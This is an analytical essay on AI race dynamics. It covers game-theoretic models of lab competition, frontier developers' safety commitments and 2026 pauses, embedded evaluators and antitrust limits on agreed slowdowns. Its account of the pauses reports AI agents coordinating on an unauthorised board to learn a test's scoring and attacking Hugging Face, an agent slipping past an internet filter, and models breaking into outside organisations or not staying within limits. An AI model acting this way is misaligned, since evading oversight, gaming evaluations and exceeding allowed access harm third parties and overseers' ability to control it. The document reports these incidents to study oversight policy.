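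The premise therefore depends on what the labs believe about the danger. If their leaders expect to lose little besides the prize in a disaster, they will race. If they expect it to kill them and everyone they know, $L$ may well be far above 462.5, and they should be careful even if nobody else is.

Fear doesn't always lead to caution, though. Suppose a lab believes that it could go fast with only a 10 percent chance of disaster, while its rival's chance is still 25 percent. If the rival is fast, the lab thinks that going fast itself would lower the overall chance of disaster from 21 to 17.5 percent, because it would sometimes win in place of a more dangerous competitor. The lab would not slow down first, however large $L$ was. If both labs think this way about each other, they can go on racing because they are afraid. Musk gave a similar reason for founding xAI.

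### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell and her colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, identified five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. In their analysis a company should cooperate when

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b > p\,c + (1-p)\,d,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the other company cooperates. The letters $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are the payoffs from mutual cooperation, cooperating alone, exploiting a cooperative rival and mutual defection. In the two-lab game they are 47.5, 19, 60 and 37.5.

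| Factor | Change in the formula | What could bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | $p$ goes up | Openness about plans and conduct |
| Shared upside | $a$ goes up | Customers who pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | $b$ goes up | A smaller loss for a careful company that comes second |
| Low advantage | $c$ goes down | Fines and liability for unsafe products |
| Shared downside | $d$ goes down | Fines and liability, or a greater fear of disaster |

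Trust alone can't solve the original two-lab game. Even a lab that is certain its rival will be careful does better by going fast, with a payoff of 60 instead of 47.5. Trust can determine the outcome only if the payoffs change, as they do with a penalty between 12.5 and 18.5.

Experience in other industries fits this. Askell and colleagues contrast two American self-regulation schemes, one in the chemical industry and one among nuclear power operators. People generally think the nuclear scheme worked better. A possible reason is that its organisers have an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can impose meaningful sanctions on operators that cheat.

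Repeated releases also make cooperation easier. A lab that cuts corners on one model can expect its rivals to do the same on the next, and a good record earns trust. Askell and her colleagues warn that single-round games like the one above probably make cooperation look too difficult. Repetition does not help if one sudden breakthrough could settle the race, because the losers would have no next round in which to retaliate. Cooperation is also harder in a close race, where a small cut in safety could decide who wins.

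They recommended that companies and others correct mistaken beliefs about the risks, do some safety research together, open AI development to more oversight and reward companies that keep to high standards. Oversight and rewards would change companies' incentives, but joint research and better information may do little if companies still gain by moving fast.

### More than two degrees of caution

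*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Each of $n$ teams has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ builds the first powerful AI, which works safely with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. When $\mu$ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

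A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At $e = 0$ the team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning in place of a rival is worth $se$. But the team would have won $1/n$ of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of $\varepsilon$. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

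$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore suggested that teams merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims.

They also worked out what happens if each team knows its own capability, or everybody's. With $\mu = 2$, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

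| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $e = 1$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, $e = 1$ | 60% | 67% | 67% |

### Why knowing more can make a race riskier or safer

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by gambling. If every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest always wins, but it limits its care to $s = \Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second team, because more caution would tempt that team to overtake it. The winner is therefore dangerous when the top two teams are nearly level, even if both are strong. If teams know only their own capabilities, the winner is dangerous only when it is weak, which requires all the others to be weak too.

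Ignorance is always safest in this model, though public information can be safer than private information when $\mu$ and $e$ are both low. This seems to be a reason against making AI development more visible, but only where that would reveal companies' capabilities. The safety procedures that companies publish under California's SB 53 reveal much less about who is ahead.

A newer model gives the opposite result for capabilities. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change their speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster could end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate $\alpha$ and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate $\beta$.

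Write $\lambda$ for the effective risk of disaster per unit of time in a race that starts with the firms level with safety. The outcomes they find are:

- If $\lambda < (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the firms race, and they can't sustain pacing.
- If $\lambda$ is between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, the firms may race or hold each other to the pace of safety. Both are stable.
- If $\lambda > (1-g)\alpha$, pacing is stable and a permanent race isn't.

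For example, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 when $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$. If safety research sped up to $g = 0.8$, they would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so pacing would become possible at a much lower risk. Funding safety research could therefore make restraint easier to sustain and the models safer.

Pacing works in the middle range because each firm can see the other's progress and respond. If one starts to race, the other races too, and both lose the benefit of safety. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm can hide its progress for some time before it deploys a model. The firm can use that time to build a lead its rival can't erase, so a long enough delay makes pacing impossible in much of the middle range. They suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay.

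The two models give different results about information because teams in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors choose only once. A team can use what it learns about a rival to decide how much risk to take, but it can't threaten to retaliate. Frontier labs make many decisions over several years, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide to the effects of visibility for now. The Armstrong model would become more relevant in a final sprint, when a lab might expect its rivals to have no time to respond.

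### When regulating a race helps and when it harms

If labs sometimes restrain themselves, a regulator isn't always necessary. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) tried to work out when one is. In their model, developers race through $W$ rounds for a prize $B$. Unsafe developers save the cost of precautions and move $s$ times as fast as safe ones ($s > 1$), but they lose everything with probability $p_r$. Developers tend to copy whichever behaviour has been earning more.

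When the race is short and the prize dwarfs the income along the way, two boundaries matter. Two safe developers share the prize after $W$ rounds, so each earns $B/2W$ per round. Two unsafe ones finish sooner and each earn $(1-p_r)sB/2W$. The developers are therefore better off as a group if they are safe when

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

Safe behaviour spreads by itself only if it also does better on average when a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. A safe developer beats nobody who is unsafe, so this takes a higher risk:

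$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries are 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, a rule that enforces safety makes the developers worse off. Above 78 percent, they choose safety without a rule. Regulation helps only between the two, where the developers all prefer safety as a group but competition pushes them away from it. With more than two teams, this middle zone grows and the zone of voluntary safety disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody who cuts corners and wins.

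The two-lab game gives a similar result. If the risk from a careful winner stays at 5 percent, a lab does best to be careful against a careful rival once the risk from a fast winner exceeds about 41 percent, and to be careful whatever its rival does once that risk exceeds 62 percent. Both results contradict the simplest form of the competition premise, since a large enough danger makes labs careful without a regulator.

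Han and colleagues found that safe developers become the norm in a long race, where ordinary income matters more than the final prize. In such a race, strict monitoring can do harm when the risk is low, because it discourages useful innovation. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), a later overview by Han's group, reports that strictness can also backfire in short races, where punishing every unsafe developer regardless of the circumstances can reduce welfare.

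These results are a poor argument against rules on catastrophic risk. "Welfare" here means the developers' average payoff. Even when Han and colleagues let a disaster spread beyond the developer that caused it, they divide the loss only among the participants in the race. In their model, speed is the better choice at a 30 percent chance of disaster, but few people would accept that chance if the disaster could kill members of the public.

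*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment with a closely related game, in which the leader's behaviour matters to the others and players who fall behind turn to unsafe development. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect $68(1-p)$ each, where $p$ is the maximum risk of a setback. Both being unsafe is therefore worse for them only if $p$ is above about 13 percent, and below that they have no dilemma for a regulator to solve.

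### One lab's restraint against a rule for all

Sceptics sometimes treat restraint by one company as useless. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much such restraint would achieve. He models three labs during a takeoff, the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable.

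A lab should accept another month of delay if that reduces the shared hazard by enough. For labs acting together, the necessary reduction is just the discount rate $r$, which is the cost of waiting. For a lab in a race it is

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

where $N$ is the number of labs, $\pi$ is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner, and $\kappa$ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning. The first term is $Nr$ because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. In Gan's main example the discount rate is 0.25 percent a month, while the racing lab's threshold is 8.3 percent. Almost all of the difference comes from the contest for the prize.

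In this example, racing labs complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 percent. If only one lab slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would reduce the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent. That reduction in risk is 27 percent of the reduction under the common rule. In the two-lab game the equivalent figure is 20 percent, because one careful lab removes 4 of the 20 percentage points of risk that two would remove.

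In both models, then, restraint by one lab helps, but much less than a rule that binds everybody. More safety research also has a limited effect. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab devotes to it from 5 to 25 percent, the labs respond by racing harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54 percent. He concludes that the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed, would not slow the race.

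The direction of these results is more believable than their size. Gan takes the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets $\kappa$ so that racing labs spend half their computing power on research. Because he built that result into the model, it can't test whether the contest makes labs race that hard. If he starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the contest explains, on average, less than half of the gap between racing and a common rule.

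One of his odder results is that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. This is more a thought experiment than a policy, because labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### What the models leave out

The models mostly assume that winning is worth far more than coming second. In the two-lab game, the loser gets nothing. If the loser instead gets a fraction of the prize whenever the winner avoids a disaster, being careful becomes the best reply to a careful rival once second place is worth about 44. Above about 82, being careful is the best choice whatever the rival does. Askell and her colleagues point out that late entrants to a market often do better than the pioneers, and that AI may be a race without a finishing line. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*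 (2026), which models two countries instead of companies, also includes the size of the winner's advantage and argues that self-interest could lead both countries to a moratorium.

Another common assumption is that the players are alike and agree about the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race with two identical players who learn about safety at the same fixed rate, and acknowledges both simplifications. Real labs differ in how far along they are and how they judge the risk, and each may think it is the safest. Such disagreements can make restraint harder than the standard models imply, as the example of the lab that trusts itself more than its rival suggests.

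In these models, a company is also a single decision-maker that cares only about its own payoff. Askell and her colleagues make this assumption to be deliberately pessimistic, but they don't believe it. Companies consist of people who care how their products affect others, and employees at technology companies have objected to some of those products. Language models are questionable substitutes for such people in experiments, because *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier models adopt more extreme policies than human players in a race game of this kind.

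A final assumption of the models is that speed and safety compete for the same resources. They often do, since a company can't use the same chips for two purposes and testing takes time. But a lab whose model leaks secrets or attacks somebody else's computers may have to stop work to repair it, and may lose customers. To the extent that safety work prevents such interruptions, a fast lab beats a careful one less often than the 80 percent of the time assumed in the two-lab game. At 60 percent, a fast lab would get 45 against a careful rival, which is less than the 47.5 it could get by being careful too.

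## What developers did when restraint was left to them

From 2023 to 2025, frontier developers promised restraint more often than they exercised it. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted some of their own work, mostly after their models had broken into other organisations' computers. The competition premise predicts the earlier record quite well. The later record counts against the simplest form of the premise, though how much depends on what the developers gave up by pausing and whether anyone outside could check the pauses.

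### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public, verifiable by outsiders and binding on every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, but no pause followed. In May Google announced that it was training its next flagship model, Gemini, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

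The letter's failure fits the competition premise but was a poor test of it. Altman said that April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, so a ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4 would have done little to hold back the leader while keeping its rivals from overtaking it. The companies would also have had to work out for themselves how to check on one another. The failure shows that an appeal doesn't stop a race, but it leaves open whether laboratories would accept a pause they could verify.

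### How well companies kept their promises

Companies were more willing to make promises that let them continue development. In July 2023, seven of them made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including to test models before release and to protect model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies against its own detailed rubric, based on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, with eleven companies scoring zero.

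These scores probably understate compliance, because a company can guard its weights well without publishing how it does so. But a promise that nobody can check does little to reassure a rival, even if the company keeps it.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Hardly any framework specified a capability level at which the company would pause development.

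The standard was demanding, and the grades apply to companies' documents, which may be better or worse than their practices. Still, if a company doesn't say when it would stop, nobody can tell whether it has broken its promise to stop.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Anthropic had been more specific than most developers. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, it pledged to pause if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

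This is about the clearest evidence for the competition premise. A company that many regarded as the most cautious in the industry concluded that it should not promise to stop alone, and made its own restraint depend on its rivals' progress.

The new policy relies more on published risk reports, so their quality matters a great deal. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the February report's section on AI that automates research. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk was very low, but METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

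OpenAI included a similar condition in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

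A conditional promise can be useful because if every company will match the others' caution, each has a reason to stay cautious, as in race models where firms keep one another to a safe pace. But such promises also let one careless developer loosen everyone else's rules, and a company that wants to relax its safeguards decides for itself whether a rival has given it cause.

### The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's pauses

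On 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability began a three-day attack on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

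OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for deployment. It also delayed its largest planned run of such training until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship.

The next interruption was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run, then announced that it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

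Later that month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given. This decision is harder to dismiss than the two-week pause because OpenAI held back a product that was nearly ready to sell, and no government had ordered it to.

### Anthropic's pauses and delays

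Anthropic kept Mythos from general release from February to June 2026. Amodei wrote in October that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

Anthropic's summer pause, like OpenAI's, followed embarrassing incidents. In July the company disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests. It had switched off the models' usual safeguards against hacking for these tests, and in one case a mistake in an outside firm's test environment gave the model access to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped outside security tests of unreleased models and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and let them return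 only once their teams had met set security criteria. Most of the training had resumed by the start of September, but some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring.

Anthropic paused some AI training after rogue agent hacks, and was the second of the leading laboratories to disclose such a pause (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Until then it had argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules.

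In the autumn Anthropic went further and delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. It moved the start from November to January, at least six weeks later, to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. In the passage from his essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the decision. He also said he would extend the delay if the company wasn't satisfied by January. If he is right that there was no incident, the delay is the best evidence here against the competition premise, because Anthropic gave up time in a close race without a scandal forcing it to.

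In the meantime, the company moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving over 100 more, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. A reader replying to StanislavKrym argued that moving researchers away from capability work is also a sacrifice, so the six weeks alone understate what the company gave up.

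Anthropic has also started its own 14-day waiting period for each new model that advances the frontier, a version of the one Amodei wants Congress to impose. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei regards Anthropic's version as an experiment and a small first step.

### What outsiders could confirm

| Restraint in 2026 | Length | What continued | What outsiders could confirm |
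|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos, February to June | About four months | Work on other models | That the model was not on general sale, but not when it was ready |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, August | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Preparation of other releases | The attack that caused it, but not the pause |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training, summer | Several weeks; longer for some environments | Other training | One related incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported separately |
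| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | Work on less capable models | Very little |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced | Sale of GPT-6 Astra | Whether the model reached the public |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | At least six weeks | Research and product releases | A statement to investors, but not the dates |
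| Anthropic's wait before using new models for capability research | 14 days per model | Safety work, and research with older models | Nothing yet |

Outsiders can usually see whether a company has released a model, but not whether it is training one. This is the main argument the newsletter Tech Trenches makes against Anthropic. It argues that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough.

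In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, which provides a partial check, so even Tech Trenches believes that the company rescheduled something. But investors had no independent evidence of when training would otherwise have started or why it didn't start then.

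The 14-day rule is harder to check because outsiders would need to know when a model finished training, whether it advanced the frontier, and which research jobs used it afterwards. Anthropic also decides what counts as capability work and what counts as exempt safety work, and the same experiment can easily serve both. Amodei himself wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he used this to argue for a law.

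### Whether anything slowed down

Anthropic's own product releases hardly slowed. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, during the pretraining delay. It did pause further general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Critics are therefore right that Anthropic kept shipping products that autumn, but this doesn't show that the training delay was fake, because a company can sell finished models while it postpones the next one.

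The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* offers better evidence, from inside the company. It reports METR's finding that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October. Anthropic's summer pause and Amodei's first call for the industry to slow down both fell in those months. The pause covered only some training environments, so the company didn't break its word, but it kept building more capable models throughout.

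METR also estimated that scores for Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The six-week delay is small beside this. Suppose Anthropic makes progress at twice its old rate, and that the delay costs it six full weeks of progress in a year. Its speed over the year, relative to the old rate, would still be

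$$\frac{2 \times (52-6)}{52} \approx 1.8.$$

The true loss is probably smaller, because other research continued. The delay still matters for Anthropic's competitive position, since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would erase about half of a three-month lead. So the delay can be substantial for Anthropic, as Amodei says, even if it barely slows progress, as his critics say.

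The 14-day wait might have a larger effect than it seems to. If it had applied to each of the three models that Anthropic finished between July and October, researchers could not have used the newest model for capability research on 42 days, about a third of those four months. They could still have used the previous model, so they would have lost only the improvement from one model to the next.

OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models throughout. In August, while OpenAI was holding back some of its training, Meta released Muse Glimmer and xAI released Grok 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after the incident that led OpenAI to pause in September. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and said the last ranked first on an index of coding agents.

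Nobody waited for the company that had stopped, with the partial exception of Meta. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down. Rivals' releases don't show that they sped up to exploit the pauses, because models released within weeks of a pause were almost certainly in preparation before it.

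Investors did not seem to punish Anthropic for delaying training. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares closed up 15.9 percent on the day Amodei published his essay. But index funds had to buy the shares that day because Anthropic was joining the MSCI indexes, so we can't tell how much of the rise was related to the delay.

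### Embedded evaluators

The obvious remedy for pauses that outsiders cannot check is to give an outsider access. In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an AI evaluator, laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what its own risk assessors have. They can publish assessments without prior approval, though Anthropic can make limited redactions, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can tell readers when Anthropic has removed something and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

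METR is the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can still publish without approval, while those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

The embedded team had worked for only about six weeks when Amodei published his second essay. The best early evidence of what such access can achieve comes from a separate METR project, which Anthropic had arranged before it promised embedded evaluators. From mid-August to late October, METR staff studied internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not to check the pauses.

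They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They thought most of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of its own AI, mainly to assist human researchers. They found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within a year, but warned that progress on these tasks might overstate progress in general.

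METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its August risk report, the company told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes Anthropic as less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators.

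The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's policy attaches consequences to how much AI speeds up its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had probably been crossed too, in a comment that appears in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A company has an interest in judging a borderline number to be below a threshold, and in this case outsiders with access noticed that the thresholds might have been crossed.

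However, the public can't check METR's reasoning. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from these reports, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He replied that the evidence was commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reason is plausible, and it shows that competition limits openness even at a company that has invited outside review.

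The embedded team has better terms, because Anthropic can redact only certain categories. One of these is architecture, which could cover much of what makes a model better, so the team's access depends heavily on how narrowly the company reads that exception. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, praises the evaluator commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI but thinks neither company has delivered fully employee-like access, largely because both have intellectual property to protect.

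Another worry is whether six people can do the work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects to the comparison with bank supervisors. Banks get whole teams with decades of experience, he says, while six people will struggle just to keep up with a frontier laboratory's internal documents. They could probably confirm something as simple as whether a large training run had started, but they could not check every job that used a new model during a 14-day wait unless the company kept good records for them.

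### The "Race to the Top"

Amodei's theory is that one company's restraint can spread without a law, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a good practice, some recruits join because of it. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and he reports that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. By "Race to the Top" he does not mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

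This mechanism is real and works against the competition premise, because it makes caution a way to win something that rivals want. Safety frameworks spread roughly as Amodei would expect. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Altman also immediately matched Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said that alignment could become "the gating factor for scaling" as the company neared the frontier, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*.

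However, the practices that spread most easily were fairly cheap. A framework takes some staff time, and a few evaluators need desks and laptops. Nobody copied the six-week delay in the days after Amodei announced it, and nine months earlier Anthropic had abandoned its most expensive promise, to pause alone. Recruits' praise is also weak evidence, since candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever the company is proud of.

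Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this defeats the purpose, because if Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set an example, it draws its rivals into that race as well as the race for better safety. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. His objection is strongest if better practices can't keep up with the added speed. METR's findings give some reason to worry about that, though they measure speed rather than safety.

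Other critics suspect that Anthropic's call for a slowdown was marketing. According to a timeline in The Next Web, the company filed confidentially for its share sale on 1 June, published a paper on 5 June calling for a coordinated slowdown, and released Fable 5 on 9 June. The timing is poor evidence of motive, because most warnings from a company that releases models or raises money nearly every month will fall near a release or a fundraising round.

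### Sacks's reply: "go ahead"

On 13 September David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, responded to the calls for pacing by telling Amodei and Altman to "go ahead". In the post, which appears in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that OpenAI and Anthropic have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow it down without anyone's permission by slowing down themselves. He added that if they demanded their preferred regulations first, he would take it as a bid for regulatory capture.

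Sacks is right that no law stops either company from pausing, and both had already done so. He also said they might want to, because a company whose model carries out a damaging cyberattack could face enormous claims for damages, and because customers prefer models that do what they are told. He thought that giving up some power for reliability was good business after the Hugging Face attack.

Sacks's account explains the timing of most of the pauses better than pure altruism does. It also shows the limit of relying on such pauses. Liability and customers give a company good reason to stop when its agents have broken into somebody's computers, but much less reason to stop over a danger that hasn't yet hurt a customer or led to a lawsuit. Anthropic's pretraining delay is the main case the account doesn't easily explain, though stolen weights would also be a commercial disaster.

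His claim about the duopoly has held up less well. Google's autumn releases suggest that at least three companies could set the pace, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue. The freedom to slow down is less useful to a company that expects to lose its position by doing so. Sacks doubted that METR was independent of Anthropic's investors and staff, and objected to its evaluators policing companies that were not at the frontier. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts free access and computing credits from the companies it works with. But without a trusted inspector, OpenAI and Anthropic would each have to take the other's word that it had paused.

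Sacks also told the two men to stop pretending that they needed a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". A few lines later he wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for them to "agree not to build it". Antitrust lawyers worry about this kind of agreement, in which the two leading companies hold back a product.

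## Whether competitors may agree to slow down

The argument that competitors can't bind one another to slow down is usually about incentives, but the law may also stop them. In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute wrote that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. If they accepted, all of them might be breaking American antitrust law, which forbids rivals to make the kind of promise that could let them stop racing one another.

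### How the Sherman Act treats a pact between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. A judge asks up to three questions in turn:

1. Did the companies agree? A company that delays a product on its own initiative doesn't violate Section 1, even if its rivals are delighted.
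2. Does the agreement do something that almost always harms competition, such as fix prices, divide up customers or limit output? If so, it is illegal *per se* (in itself), and the companies don't get to justify it.
3. If not, do its benefits for competition outweigh the harm? Lawyers call this test the "rule of reason", and it covers most agreements between competitors.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that limiting output includes limiting the development or availability of a product. An agreement to stop training and releasing models therefore has the form of a per se antitrust violation.

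In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that output limits are ordinarily illegal per se, but it weighed the effects of a cap on televised college football games because college sport can't exist unless the teams agree on some rules. The Court still ruled against the NCAA. AI developers would have trouble claiming even that exception, since they have been making models for years without one another's consent.

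### Why safety is a weak defence

The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

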